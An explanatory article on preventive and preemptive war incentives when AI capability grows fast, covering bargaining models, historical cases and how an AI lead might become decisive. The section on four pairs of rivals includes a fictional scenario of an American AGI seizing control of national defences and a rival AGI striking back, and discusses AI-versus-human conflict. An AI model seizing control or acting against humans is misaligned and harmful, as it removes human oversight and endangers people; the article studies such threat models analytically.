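# First-strike incentives between weaker and stronger powers when AI capability grows fast

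## What is a first-strike incentive, and who are the two sides?

A first-strike incentive is a reason to attack an opponent before the opponent attacks. Even without greed or hatred, a government that expects to be much weaker in ten years may decide that a war now, however bad, is better than whatever a stronger neighbour could demand later. Historians have found this reasoning behind several major wars. Researchers now ask whether fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) could produce it again, because an AI programme might shift the balance between two rivals in a few years or even months, whereas industrial growth took decades.

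Suppose two countries, A and B, each have missiles that could wreck the other's cities, and neither can stop an attack. B's factories, run largely by AI, have begun producing interceptors at a pace A cannot match, and A's intelligence service estimates that in two years hardly any of A's missiles would get through. From then on, B could destroy A or dictate terms to it at little risk. Although B has threatened nobody, A's leaders must choose between starting a terrible war while their missiles still work and accepting lasting dependence on B's goodwill.

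If A attacks on these grounds, it makes a **preventive attack**, which means it strikes because it expects B to become too strong later, even though B is not about to attack. B's generals can follow A's reasoning, and if they come to believe that A is about to attack, they have a reason to attack first. An attack made for that reason is a **preemptive attack**. Whichever attack came first would be a **first strike**, meant to destroy or disable the other side's ability to resist or retaliate.

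The **power shift** is the change over those two years in each country's chance of winning a war. B is the **rising side** and A the **declining side**, even though they are equals today. The two years are A's **window**, the limited period in which an attack could still succeed or prevent the other side's dominance. B might offer a treaty under which it never uses its coming superiority and A does not attack the factories. Both would prefer that to war, but A knows that nothing would make B keep its promise once the interceptors were ready. Political scientists call this a **commitment problem**, in which both sides prefer a deal to war but at least one cannot convince the other that it will keep the deal later. James Fearon's 1995 bargaining model specifies when this problem leads to war.

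### Preventive and preemptive attack

*Striking First*, a 2006 study from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, distinguishes preemptive from preventive attacks by motive. A preemptive attacker wants to strike first in a war it believes is about to start, while a preventive attacker wants to fight early because it expects worse terms if it waits. The US Department of Defense reserved the word "preemptive" for attacks made on "incontrovertible evidence" that an enemy attack is imminent. *Striking First* rejects that test as too narrow for analysis, since a state that strikes on strong suspicion has the same motive as one that strikes on proof. A preventive attacker doesn't need to think war is certain either; it may be enough that the rival might attack one day and that the harm would be unbearable.

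Leaders considering preemption need to know whether the enemy is about to attack, which is hard to judge from troop movements because preparations for attack and defence can look alike. Leaders considering prevention instead need to forecast the enemy's strength years ahead, and such forecasts can be wrong. In 1914, German leaders overestimated how fast Russia's economy was growing and thought its industry would soon make it too powerful to defeat. That belief helped bring on the war.

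Clear cases of preemption are very rare. *Striking First* treats Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt and Syria as arguably the only unambiguous preemptive war of the preceding hundred years, and finds preventive wars more common, though still infrequent. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually does not accept a preventive one, so governments have a motive to call preventive attacks preemptive. News readers could therefore easily think that preemption is the more common of the two. Washington and London described the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preemption, although Iraq was not poised to attack. Israeli officials likewise called their June 2025 attack on Iran preemptive, although its purpose was to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon later.

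Some cases have features of both. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, its leaders feared a danger that was still years away, but they thought they had to act at once or lose the chance. Fast AI progress could create many such cases. If a rival's lead might become impossible to overcome within weeks, leaders considering a preventive attack would have little more time to decide than leaders who expect an imminent attack, and they would be acting on a forecast instead of on signs of an attack.

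"Attack" also has a broad meaning here. In a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist Karl Mueller uses "preventive attack" to mean any use of force, or of associated means such as cyberattack, to halt or slow a rival's "real or imagined progress" in AI. The methods he lists include missile strikes on data centres and chip factories, subtle sabotage, and the assassination of researchers. Many of these would not look like the start of a war, and the victim might not know who was responsible.

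### Who is stronger, and who is gaining

A side has a motive for a preventive attack when it expects its chance of winning a war to be worse later than it is now. The current balance of power, meaning which side would probably win a war fought today, affects whether the attack could work and what losses it would bring. Popular accounts of first strikes often consider only the current balance, and picture either a bully crushing a weakling or a desperate underdog.

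| Level today | Direction | Example | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Declining | United States facing the Soviet Union, 1945–1954 | The lead shrinks, so there is a reason to attack while it lasts |
| Weaker | Rising | Soviet Union facing the United States, 1945–1954 | The gap closes, so there is a reason to avoid war and protect the build-up |
| Stronger | Rising | United States facing Japan, 1941 | The lead grows, so there is little reason to hurry |
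| Weaker | Declining | Japan facing the United States, 1941 | Strength drains away, so there is a reason to gamble early |

The four positions make up only two kinds of rivalry, because one side's relative gain is the other's loss. In both kinds, the declining side has the preventive motive. In the Cold War example, the declining side was the stronger power, and it did not attack. In 1941 it was the weaker power, Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor as an American oil embargo reduced its capacity to fight. *Striking First* does not count that attack as preventive, because Japan wanted to keep the American fleet from interfering with a planned conquest of Southeast Asia.

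"Declining" here means declining relative to the rival. A country whose economy and army both grow fast can be the declining side if its opponent grows faster. The term also refers to expected future change, which may differ from the trend so far. A state that has just built the first **artificial general intelligence** (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks) has been rising steeply, but if it expects others to build their own within a year, it expects to lose ground from then on. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios for preventive war over AGI and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They thought a state was relatively more likely to start such a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

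The rising side may strike to preempt an attack. It would rather wait, but it may come to think that the declining side will attack first. Weakness can increase this incentive, because a weak state that expects an attack to end in its overthrow has little left to lose. Threats of retaliation then do little to deter it, and surprise may be the only advantage it can get.

### Four pairs of rivals

Scholars developed theories of preventive war with ordinary states in mind. These states' economies rarely grow by more than 10% in a year, and they cannot copy their land or people. Most defeats leave the population alive, and often leave a government to negotiate with. Some of the four pairs of rivals below differ from this pattern much more than others.

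**States with AI programmes** differ from it least. Their populations and territories are as fixed as ever, and the nuclear powers among them can still destroy one another. But their AI programmes may advance much faster than the states themselves. A trained AI model is a computer file, which its owner can copy to another site and a spy can steal, so a strike on data centres might delay a rival without destroying what it has learned. There are real precedents for this pair, above all the attacks that states made or considered against each other's nuclear programmes.

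**Humans and AI systems** differ from each other more than any two states do. People take about twenty years to raise and educate, but Mark Gubrud, then a researcher at the University of Maryland, pointed out in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that factories could turn out copies of a capable AI as fast as they could make the hardware. If AI systems also took over improving AI systems, progress might become very fast, which writers on the subject call an **intelligence explosion**. The result could be **superintelligence**, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Destruction would also mean different things to the two sides. Human extinction is final, but deleting one copy of an AI may achieve nothing if another runs elsewhere, so a human first strike would have to find every copy. Whether an AI would regard deletion as a loss depends on its goals,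 and no historical case bears directly on how it would act.

**Two advanced AIs** would share these abilities, and each would face an opponent that could grow and copy itself just as fast. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the US Marine Corps University, imagines an American AGI taking control of the country's defences on 27 May 2030. Within twelve hours a Chinese AGI rates the threat as near certain and responds worldwide, and the two destroy each other along with most modern technology. The story is fiction and gives no evidence about how AIs would decide, but it shows how short a window could become, with the takeover and the response both over before a human government had met to discuss them. Two AIs might also have options that states lack, such as inspecting each other's code or merging.

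The remaining pair, which is entirely speculative, is two **post-human civilisations** in different star systems. A post-human civilisation is a society of AIs, uploaded minds (human minds running on computers) or radically altered descendants of humans. Light from the nearest star takes more than four years to reach us, so each civilisation would see the other as it was years ago, and any attack would arrive after the target had had years more to grow. If the target had spread copies of itself to several systems, destroying one settlement would leave survivors with a grievance. Gubrud thought that if settlements were far enough apart, ordering a first strike would not be sensible.

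### How the idea developed

The Athenian historian Thucydides wrote that the truest cause of the war between Athens and Sparta (431–404 BC) was the growth of Athenian power and the fear this produced in Sparta. In the terms used above, Sparta was the declining side.

The atomic bomb made the question urgent again. Until 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and many American officers and officials, as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. In May 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked President Eisenhower to consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. By that autumn he had approved a policy paper that rejected preventive war.

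Strategists such as Albert Wohlstetter and Thomas Schelling worked out why some balances of nuclear weapons are safer than others. Schelling described how two sides that both want peace could still fight, each attacking only because it fears that the other is about to attack out of the same fear. The strategists' remedy was **second-strike capability**, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after being hit by a first strike. When both sides have it, they can reach **crisis stability**, in which neither gains by striking first even when it fears war.

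In a paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology, Gubrud asked whether that stability would survive machines that build copies of themselves. The paper contains one of the earliest known uses of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". He supposed that self-replicating manufacturing devices might double their number in as little as fifteen minutes. Each generation by which a side lagged its rival would then roughly double its disadvantage in forces, so a side that started one hour late would be outnumbered sixteen to one. Gubrud thought even a few-to-one imbalance might be enough to assure success in a surprise attack.

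Gubrud thought both sides could have a reason to strike. A country with poorer technology or resources might begin its build-up in secret and then use its early lead before losing it. A long-standing superpower might see a competitor catching up fast and attack to stop it. (He called the superpower's attack preemptive, but by the definitions above it would be preventive.) He also doubted that any country would gain a lead big enough to disarm all its rivals, and he expected nuclear weapons to deter for a long time. He thought fear of such a lead was the strongest reason to expect an arms race. Nobody has built his replicating devices, but part of the argument does not need them because, as he noted, a production system run entirely by AI can in principle also reproduce itself, though more slowly.

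Two later books extended the subject beyond states. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that humans would fight one another over whether to build godlike machines. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term **decisive strategic advantage**, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses.

The idea became prominent in AI policy in 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). Great powers would deter one another from seizing control through AI by threatening to sabotage any project with that aim. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in reply, called the proposal compelling but favored mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider preventive conflict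 quite likely, but Burdette and Demelash do not. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to give any state confidence in a disarming strike against well-protected nuclear forces. Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of such a strike could be enough to cause conflict.

Mueller's point implies that advisers may add to the risk of war when they persuade leaders that AI will change the world. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of the founders of the AI company Anthropic, took from Burdette and Demelash's paper that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Clark grants, however, that most people would reject keeping leaders uninformed.

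*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI sector and defences resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes. It offers no plan for winning or slowing the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of formal games, a method taken from the early nuclear strategists. When Root added shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or the loss of control over it, the players could find reasons to cooperate against AI's spread.

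## When does an expected shift of power make fighting now better than a deal?

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that a power shift alone does not explain preventive war, although many writers have treated it as sufficient, because that account leaves out the rising side. A state that is weak today and will be strong tomorrow badly wants to avoid a war today, and it can offer its rival concessions now and promises about later. An explanation of preventive war has to show why no such offer is good enough. Fearon's explanation is a mathematical model, so its conclusions are deduced from assumptions, and the numbers only illustrate them.

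### Why some deal should suit both sides

Two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory, and the whole of it is worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, B wins everything with probability 1 − p, and the fighting destroys a share d of the prize. (Fearon subtracts a fixed cost from each side's winnings instead. The destroyed share comes from Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, and makes the arithmetic easier.)

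On average A gets p(1 − d) from a war, so it accepts any peaceful share at least that large. B gets (1 − p)(1 − d), so it accepts any deal that gives A no more than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). With even odds and a fifth of the prize destroyed (p = 0.5, d = 0.2), A accepts 0.4 or more, and B accepts A having up to 0.6. Any split between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both better off than war. Fearon calls this interval the **bargaining range**, and in this version its width always equals d, the share that war would destroy.

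The sides need not be equal. If A has a 90% chance of winning, the range for A's share runs from 0.72 to 0.92, leaving B between 0.08 and 0.28. Those are poor terms, but B would get only 0.08 on average by fighting. Weakness by itself therefore does not give a state a reason to fight.

Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. There must be one true probability of victory, even if the states misjudge it; neither side can enjoy gambling for its own sake; and the prize must be divisible. The third looks doubtful for a prize such as a throne, but states can make up the difference with money or concessions on other matters. They could also hold a lottery, as Fearon says Mafia bosses apparently did with construction contracts to avoid a war among families. Powell adds that if two states tossed a coin weighted to match the odds of the war, both would gain on average because nothing would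 be destroyed. But the loser of the toss could refuse to hand over the prize, so Powell treats an indivisible prize as another case of promises that nobody can enforce.

### Two ways to miss the deal

The two sides may disagree about how likely each is to win. In Fearon's example, two players bargain over $100, and war would cost each of them $20. If both are sure of winning, each expects $80 from a war and refuses anything less, so no split satisfies them both. Talking may not help, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and a side with real proof may not be able to show it. In 1904 Japan knew that its army was better than the Russians believed, but it could hardly explain this to them without revealing how it planned to win.

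A commitment problem can arise even when the two sides agree about everything, including the odds, the costs and each other's motives. In preventive war, this agreement contributes to the problem because both sides can see the shift coming. Fearon stresses that the declining side in his model fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it fears a later attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the LessWrong forum, applies both mechanisms to the period before one state develops superintelligence and puts more weight on the second. The philosopher Simon Goldstein has applied the same kind of model to humans and AI systems.

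### The condition for preventive war

Suppose the dispute repeats. In each period, such as a year, the prize yields 1 and the two sides divide it again. A payoff one period away is worth δ times the same payoff today, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. Holding the whole prize forever is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

The rising side wins a war fought now with probability p₁, and a war fought in any later period with the higher probability p₂. War imposes a one-time loss of c on the declining side, and the winner keeps the whole prize permanently. In every period the rising side demands a share, and the declining side either submits or fights. Such a game can be solved by working backward from the end.

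1. After the shift, the declining side could fight and expect (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c. The rising side knows this and demands just enough to make submission equally good. Peace from then on is therefore worth that same amount to the declining side.
2. Today, the most the rising side can hand over is the whole of this period's prize, worth 1. The best possible peace is worth 1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c].
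3. War today is worth (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c.

War beats the best possible peace when the third amount exceeds the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and cancelling gives Fearon's condition:

**δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²**

The left side measures the shift in power, slightly discounted. The right side measures the cost of war, which the squared term makes surprisingly small. One factor of 1 − δ spreads a one-time cost over infinitely many periods. The other appears because peace only postpones the cost by one period. After the shift, the rising side's demands take away everything the declining side saved by not fighting, so the declining side still loses the equivalent of c.

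Fearon adds that the declining side has a commitment problem of its own. If it could commit to fighting in the second period rather than accepting worse terms, the rising side could not use its new strength to demand more, and the declining side would have no reason to fight in the first period. But both sides know in advance that once the rising side makes the harsher demand, the declining side will gain nothing by fighting.

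### Two cases in numbers

Let δ be 0.9, so the whole prize is worth 10, and let p₁ be 0.3. The declining side is stronger today, with a 70% chance of winning, so war now is worth 7 − c to it.

Suppose first that the rising side's chance will go up only to 0.35. Then δp₂ − p₁ is 0.315 − 0.3, or 0.015, and c(1 − δ)² is 0.01c. Fighting now is better than a deal only if c is below 1.5, which is 15% of the value of the prize.

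Now suppose the chance will jump to 0.8. The left side becomes 0.72 − 0.3, or 0.42, which wrongly implies that war is better than peace for any c below 42, even though the prize is worth only 10. The error arises because the derivation values peace after the shift at 2 − c for the declining side, which is negative once c passes 2. A state in that position would give up everything and get 0. Fearon limits demands to shares between 0 and 1 but leaves that limit out of his condition, so it has to be added: the bracket in step 2 can never fall below 0. The best peace is then worth 1, the whole prize for one period and nothing afterwards. War is worth 7 − c, so it is better as long as c is below 6.

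The next table gives, for several sizes of shift, the highest cost of war at which fighting now is still better than a deal. The last column has the declining side make the later offers instead, and assumes that war costs both sides the same.

| Rising side's later chance of winning (p₂) | Highest c if the rising side makes the later offers | Highest c if the declining side makes them |
|---|---|---|
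| 0.33 | War never pays | War never pays |
| 0.35 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.37 | 3.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 2.2 |

In the middle column, almost all of the change occurs between 0.33 and 0.40. A shift of seven percentage points takes the declining side from never fighting to accepting a war that costs 60% of the prize. A bigger shift does not make it accept a costlier war, because a side facing such a costly war already expects to end up with 0.

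The last column is far lower because the side that makes the later offers keeps what is saved by avoiding war. Real bargaining presumably falls between the two assumptions. Fearon's inequality uses the one that makes war more likely, so it doesn't show that small shifts usually cause wars. But with a jump to 0.8, the declining side would accept substantial losses to fight now under either assumption.

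In these calculations, 0 is the value of losing the prize but surviving. If a side expected its stronger rival to exterminate it, its worst outcome would be worth less than 0, and it would accept heavier losses in a war to avoid that outcome.

### Sudden shifts and gradual ones

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same mechanism in models of coups, secessionist civil wars and preventive wars. Each side in these models can use force to secure a certain payoff for itself, whatever the other does. Call this amount M₁ for the rising side and M₂ for the declining side, and let B be the value of everything they have to divide, now and in future. Then B − (M₁ + M₂) is what peace saves. Conflict is certain if, in any one period,

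**δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]**

In words, the shift in power within a single period is larger than the savings from peace. To keep the peace, the rising side must offer the declining side at least M₂. It can hand over this period's prize immediately, but the rest of the offer is a promise, and nobody will believe that it will later settle for less than it could then take by force. If its power grows enough from one period to the next, the believable part of the offer is worth less than M₂.

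For two patient sides (δ close to 1) and a war that destroys a share d of the prize, the condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of winning. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, Δ must exceed 0.25, for instance a jump from 0.5 to more than 0.75 in one period. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, because Δ cannot exceed 1. In this model Powell has the declining side make the offers, which partly explains why his condition requires a much larger shift than Fearon's. He also makes the loss from war grow with the value of the prize, whereas a single fixed loss such as Fearon's c becomes negligible relative to an endless stream of benefits as the sides grow more patient.

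In Fearon's model, a sudden shift of power can lead to war where a gradual one would not. Suppose c = 2 and the rising side's chance of winning grows from 0.3 to 0.8. If it grows in one jump, war is worth 5 to the declining side and the best peace only 1. If it grows in ten steps of 0.05, the rising side can leave its rival 0.95 of the first period's prize, 0.90 of the second's and so on down to 0.50 of the tenth's. Each concession compensates the declining side for the power it loses in that period, so it never does better by fighting, even though it gets nothing once the rise is complete. In the sudden case, the rising side would have to compensate its rival for all ten steps in one period, and that period's prize is too small.

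The total size of a power shift is therefore a poor guide to the danger unless we also know how long the two sides have to make and deliver concessions. Meeting the condition guarantees war between sides of the kind Powell describes, but war is still possible when it is not met, because several moderate shifts in quick succession can add up.

Powell doubted that differences in economic growth have shifted military power fast enough to cause war in this way, though he conceded that it is very hard to find realistic values for such a simple model. His doubt is about ordinary growth and would not extend to a technology that compressed decades of change into a few months, if one existed. Powell also treats the fear of an imminent attack as a shift of this type, because a state that waits gives its opponent the advantage of striking first.

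### When the disputed thing is itself a source of power

A state that gives up a fortress, unlike one that gives up a fishing ground, loses some of its ability to refuse the next demand. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) call this "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, only for them to come back for more. Baliga and Sjöström reserve "Thucydides trap" for shifts in power that come from outside the bargain.

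Powell reports that Fearon, in an unpublished 1996 paper, found that conceding territory can avert war even when the loss lowers a state's odds of victory, provided that those odds change smoothly with the territory each side holds. The demanding side takes one thin slice after another, each time leaving the other side indifferent between yielding and fighting. Both sides foresee the eventual result, but neither can gain at any point by starting a war.

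A deal can fail when ceding one slice of territory abruptly changes the odds of winning a war. Powell's examples are a mountain pass, a ridge or a river that gives its holder a military advantage. The size of the jump needed to cause war again depends on who makes the offers. If the side that wants more territory makes them, a jump of any size can lead to war between patient sides. If the side under pressure makes them, it keeps the savings from peace as a cushion, and war becomes certain only when the jump exceeds d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, that threshold is 0.25.

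Fearon thinks a problem like this may help explain why Finland refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands. The Finns could have spared the islands, but they did not trust Stalin to stop there. Advanced chips or a copy of a powerful AI model might be concessions of the same kind, since the receiver could use them to gain more power. Fearon's model does not determine whether handing them over would change the balance smoothly or abruptly.

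### How well the premises hold

Fearon and Powell start by assuming that each state acts as a single rational player, but Powell drops this assumption in one variant. Suppose, for illustration, that war has even odds and destroys a tenth of the prize. Two states acting as single players could then settle on any share for the first state between 0.45 and 0.55. But suppose whoever governs the first state keeps three-quarters of its resources, and its leader has a 50% chance of staying in office in peacetime and an 80% chance after a victory. This leader does better by fighting unless the other state offers about 0.59, which is more than it will give. War follows even though power is not shifting between the states, because peace would shift power within the first state.

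The second premise is that nobody can enforce a deal. If an outside power can punish a breach, the rising side's promises become believable and the argument for war fails. The premise seems to hold between great powers. Fearon's example is a hypothetical Russian promise, before 1914, to show restraint in the Balkans. He thinks it was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He doubts that preventive reasoning caused the First World War by itself, but thinks it made Berlin much more willing to risk war.

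The weakest assumption is probably that war settles the matter for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticized such theories for not explaining how fighting would remove the problem that caused it. A defeated rival may rebuild. In the case where p₂ is 0.8, suppose victory gives the declining side the whole prize for only five periods, after which the rival again has a 0.8 chance of winning. The highest cost at which fighting is better than a deal then drops from 6 to about 1.7. An attack that destroyed a rival's factories but not its knowledge would be closer to this case than to Fearon's, in which war is final.

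These models also imply that a rising side should avoid conflict and let its power grow. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) object that weak but rising states have started major wars, citing Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Japan is a debatable example because by 1941 it was losing ground to the United States. Germany fits their objection better, and it suggests that the models leave out some reason states fight.

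Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is almost like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, the preventive-war inequality can identify situations where war is a serious possibility, but it would be rash to use it to predict when war will start.

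### Shifts that are hidden or chosen

In Fearon's model, the power shift happens without either state choosing it, and both see it coming. Real states often choose to become stronger, for example by building a weapon, and they may do it in secret. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, models this choice. If the rival can see the investment and would attack to stop it, a state that foresees the attack does not invest. Perfect visibility should therefore prevent both the power shifts large enough to justify a preventive war and the wars themselves.

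A declining state may attack because it suspects its rival is arming in secret. Suppose it thinks there is a probability q that the rival is building a weapon that will raise the rival's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.8 next period. Without the weapon, the chance stays at 0.3. With a discount factor δ = 0.9 and losses from war c = 5, war now is worth 2 to the declining state. Waiting is worth at most 1 today, plus nothing later if the weapon exists or a discounted 1.8 if it doesn't. The expected value of waiting is at most 1 + 1.8(1 − q), which falls below 2 once q passes 0.44. If c is only 2, the threshold drops to 0.11. A state that expects fairly small losses from war would therefore attack even if it thought the weapon very probably didn't exist.

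Neither side can always make the same choice here. If the declining side never attacked, its rival would always build the weapon, but if the rival always built it, the declining side would always attack and the building would be wasted. So the rival sometimes arms and the declining side sometimes attacks, and some of those attacks hit states that were not building the weapon. Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

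In *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe found that when one side already has a new military technology, war is more likely if the expected shift of power is large, probable and lasting. War can also start before either side has the technology. This is more likely when one side has a better chance of getting it first, and when both expect war as soon as either succeeds, because they then lose less peace by fighting early.

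In a later model of nuclear programmes (2016), Bas and Coe assume that the worried state has imperfect intelligence about its rival's progress. The worried state has a reason to wait until it believes the programme is near success, because the programme may stall without an attack. But waiting depends on progress being slow. If a programme could go from an early stage to completion between two intelligence reports, the worried state would have to decide whether to attack while it still knew very little.

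## How fast can a lead in AI become decisive?

An AI programme could advance faster than a rival's intelligence services can report only if AI progress became much faster than it is now. People who expect this to happen and to give the leader a decisive strategic advantage rely on four premises: (1) AI will speed up AI research; (2) a small lead will widen as a result; (3) the leader will turn the wider lead into economic and military power; and (4) rivals will not catch up in time by copying or stealing the leader's work. Some measurements bear on the first premise. The second follows from the first mostly by arithmetic, and the other two rest on analogies, simple models and guesses about conditions that have never existed.

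How large a lead must be to count as decisive depends on the definition. Bostrom requires only that the leader could dominate all its rivals, while *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also requires that it could keep its position indefinitely. That paper calls the capabilities behind claims of a decisive lead speculative, but says foreign governments might still be extremely concerned. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that a state could be almost certain to win and still suffer heavy losses. For instance, it would be risking its own cities if some of its rival's nuclear weapons survived, so it might prefer never to use its advantage.

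### AI research that speeds itself up

AI companies already delegate much of their research to AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from tasks that take seconds in 2023. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year.

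Both percentages come from the company itself, and neither measures how much AI speeds up research. A laboratory where AI writes four-fifths of the code could still be held up by slow experiments. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic and OpenAI, acknowledge that AI systems can do well on tests without raising productivity in practice. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains so far are smaller than an intelligence explosion would require, though newer systems are probably getting close.

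A lead in AI could grow quickly through a feedback loop. Once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading company's computing hardware could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. The AI workforce would then make its own software more efficient, which would let the same chips run more and better researchers. Better software can be used almost at once, while using better chips usually means waiting years for factories. Chan and colleagues estimate that with research fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold in months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

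Whether this loop accelerates or fades depends on how quickly new discoveries get harder to make. Researchers call the returns to research effort r. If r is below 1, discoveries get harder faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. At 1 the pace stays the same, and above 1 it increases. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half of full automation.

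Many obstacles could slow or prevent such an acceleration. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and researchers need scarce chips to test their ideas. Nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. The estimates of r also come from thin data and simplified models, so they justify planning for a tenfold acceleration but not forecasting one.

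### How a constant lag becomes a growing gap

Gubrud's arithmetic for self-replicating machines applies to anything that doubles at a steady rate, including AI capability. If a follower repeats everything the leader does a time L later, and capability doubles every T, the leader is L/T doublings ahead:

**ratio = 2^(L/T)**

The table keeps the lag fixed at four months and changes only the speed of progress.

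| Capability doubles every | Doublings in four months | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1 | 2 |
| Two months | 2 | 4 |
| One month | 4 | 16 |
| Twelve days | 10 | about 1,000 |
| One week | 17 | over 100,000 |

After a tenfold acceleration, a doubling time of four months would become twelve days. The follower does not fall further behind in time in any of these cases. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compares the situation to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. At full speed they are still three seconds apart, but the distance between them is much greater. This is why Delaney cares about the gap in capabilities and says that crossing any particular threshold a week early would not give a country supremacy.

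Kokotajlo wrote that post to correct his earlier argument. He had claimed that in a takeoff 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of four months to three years would probably be decisive, and that a leader could plausibly hold such a lead for a few years. Later he noticed that a lead measured in time tends to shrink when everybody speeds up. A project stays ahead by having ideas that others lack, and if the whole field finds ideas ten times as fast, the project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead. If it makes only a tenth of the discoveries it uses and takes the rest from public work, most of what speeds it up also speeds up its rivals.

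In the formula, L then falls along with T. A four-month lag with four-month doublings gives a ratio of 2, and so does a one-week lag with one-week doublings. The enormous ratios in the table arise only if the leader's acceleration comes mainly from work it keeps to itself. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough, but he gave no calculation for that figure.

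Measured AI capability is also an unreliable guide to military power. A workforce of AI researchers 16 times as large does not make its owner's army 16 times as strong, and a doubled test score may reflect a large change in what a military can do or none. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Two governments could agree that one of them leads by four months and still disagree about who would win a war. In Fearon's model, such disagreement can lead to war even without a power shift.

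### From better AI to a stronger country

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that a short lead in AI could be decisive militarily. His main analogy is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition fought an Iraqi army of roughly its own size. The ground war took 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, he reasoned, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. In a rapid intelligence explosion, he thought, a few months might be enough.

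If weapons advance as fast as research does, two or three years at ten times the normal speed amount to 20 or 30 years of normal progress. But the Iraqi army faced weapons that American factories had already built and that soldiers had trained to use. Sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite object that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them.

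Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that soon after AGI the stock of factories and machines might double about once a year. By the lag formula, a four-month lead would then give the leader 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, times the follower's industrial capacity. If the leader's software doubled every week, the same lead would give it over 100,000 times the follower's AI capability. The leader would then have extraordinary designs but only about a quarter more factories to build them in. Better designs might greatly increase each factory's output, and according to a later note in the essay, faster physical growth seems more plausible if the software explosion comes first.

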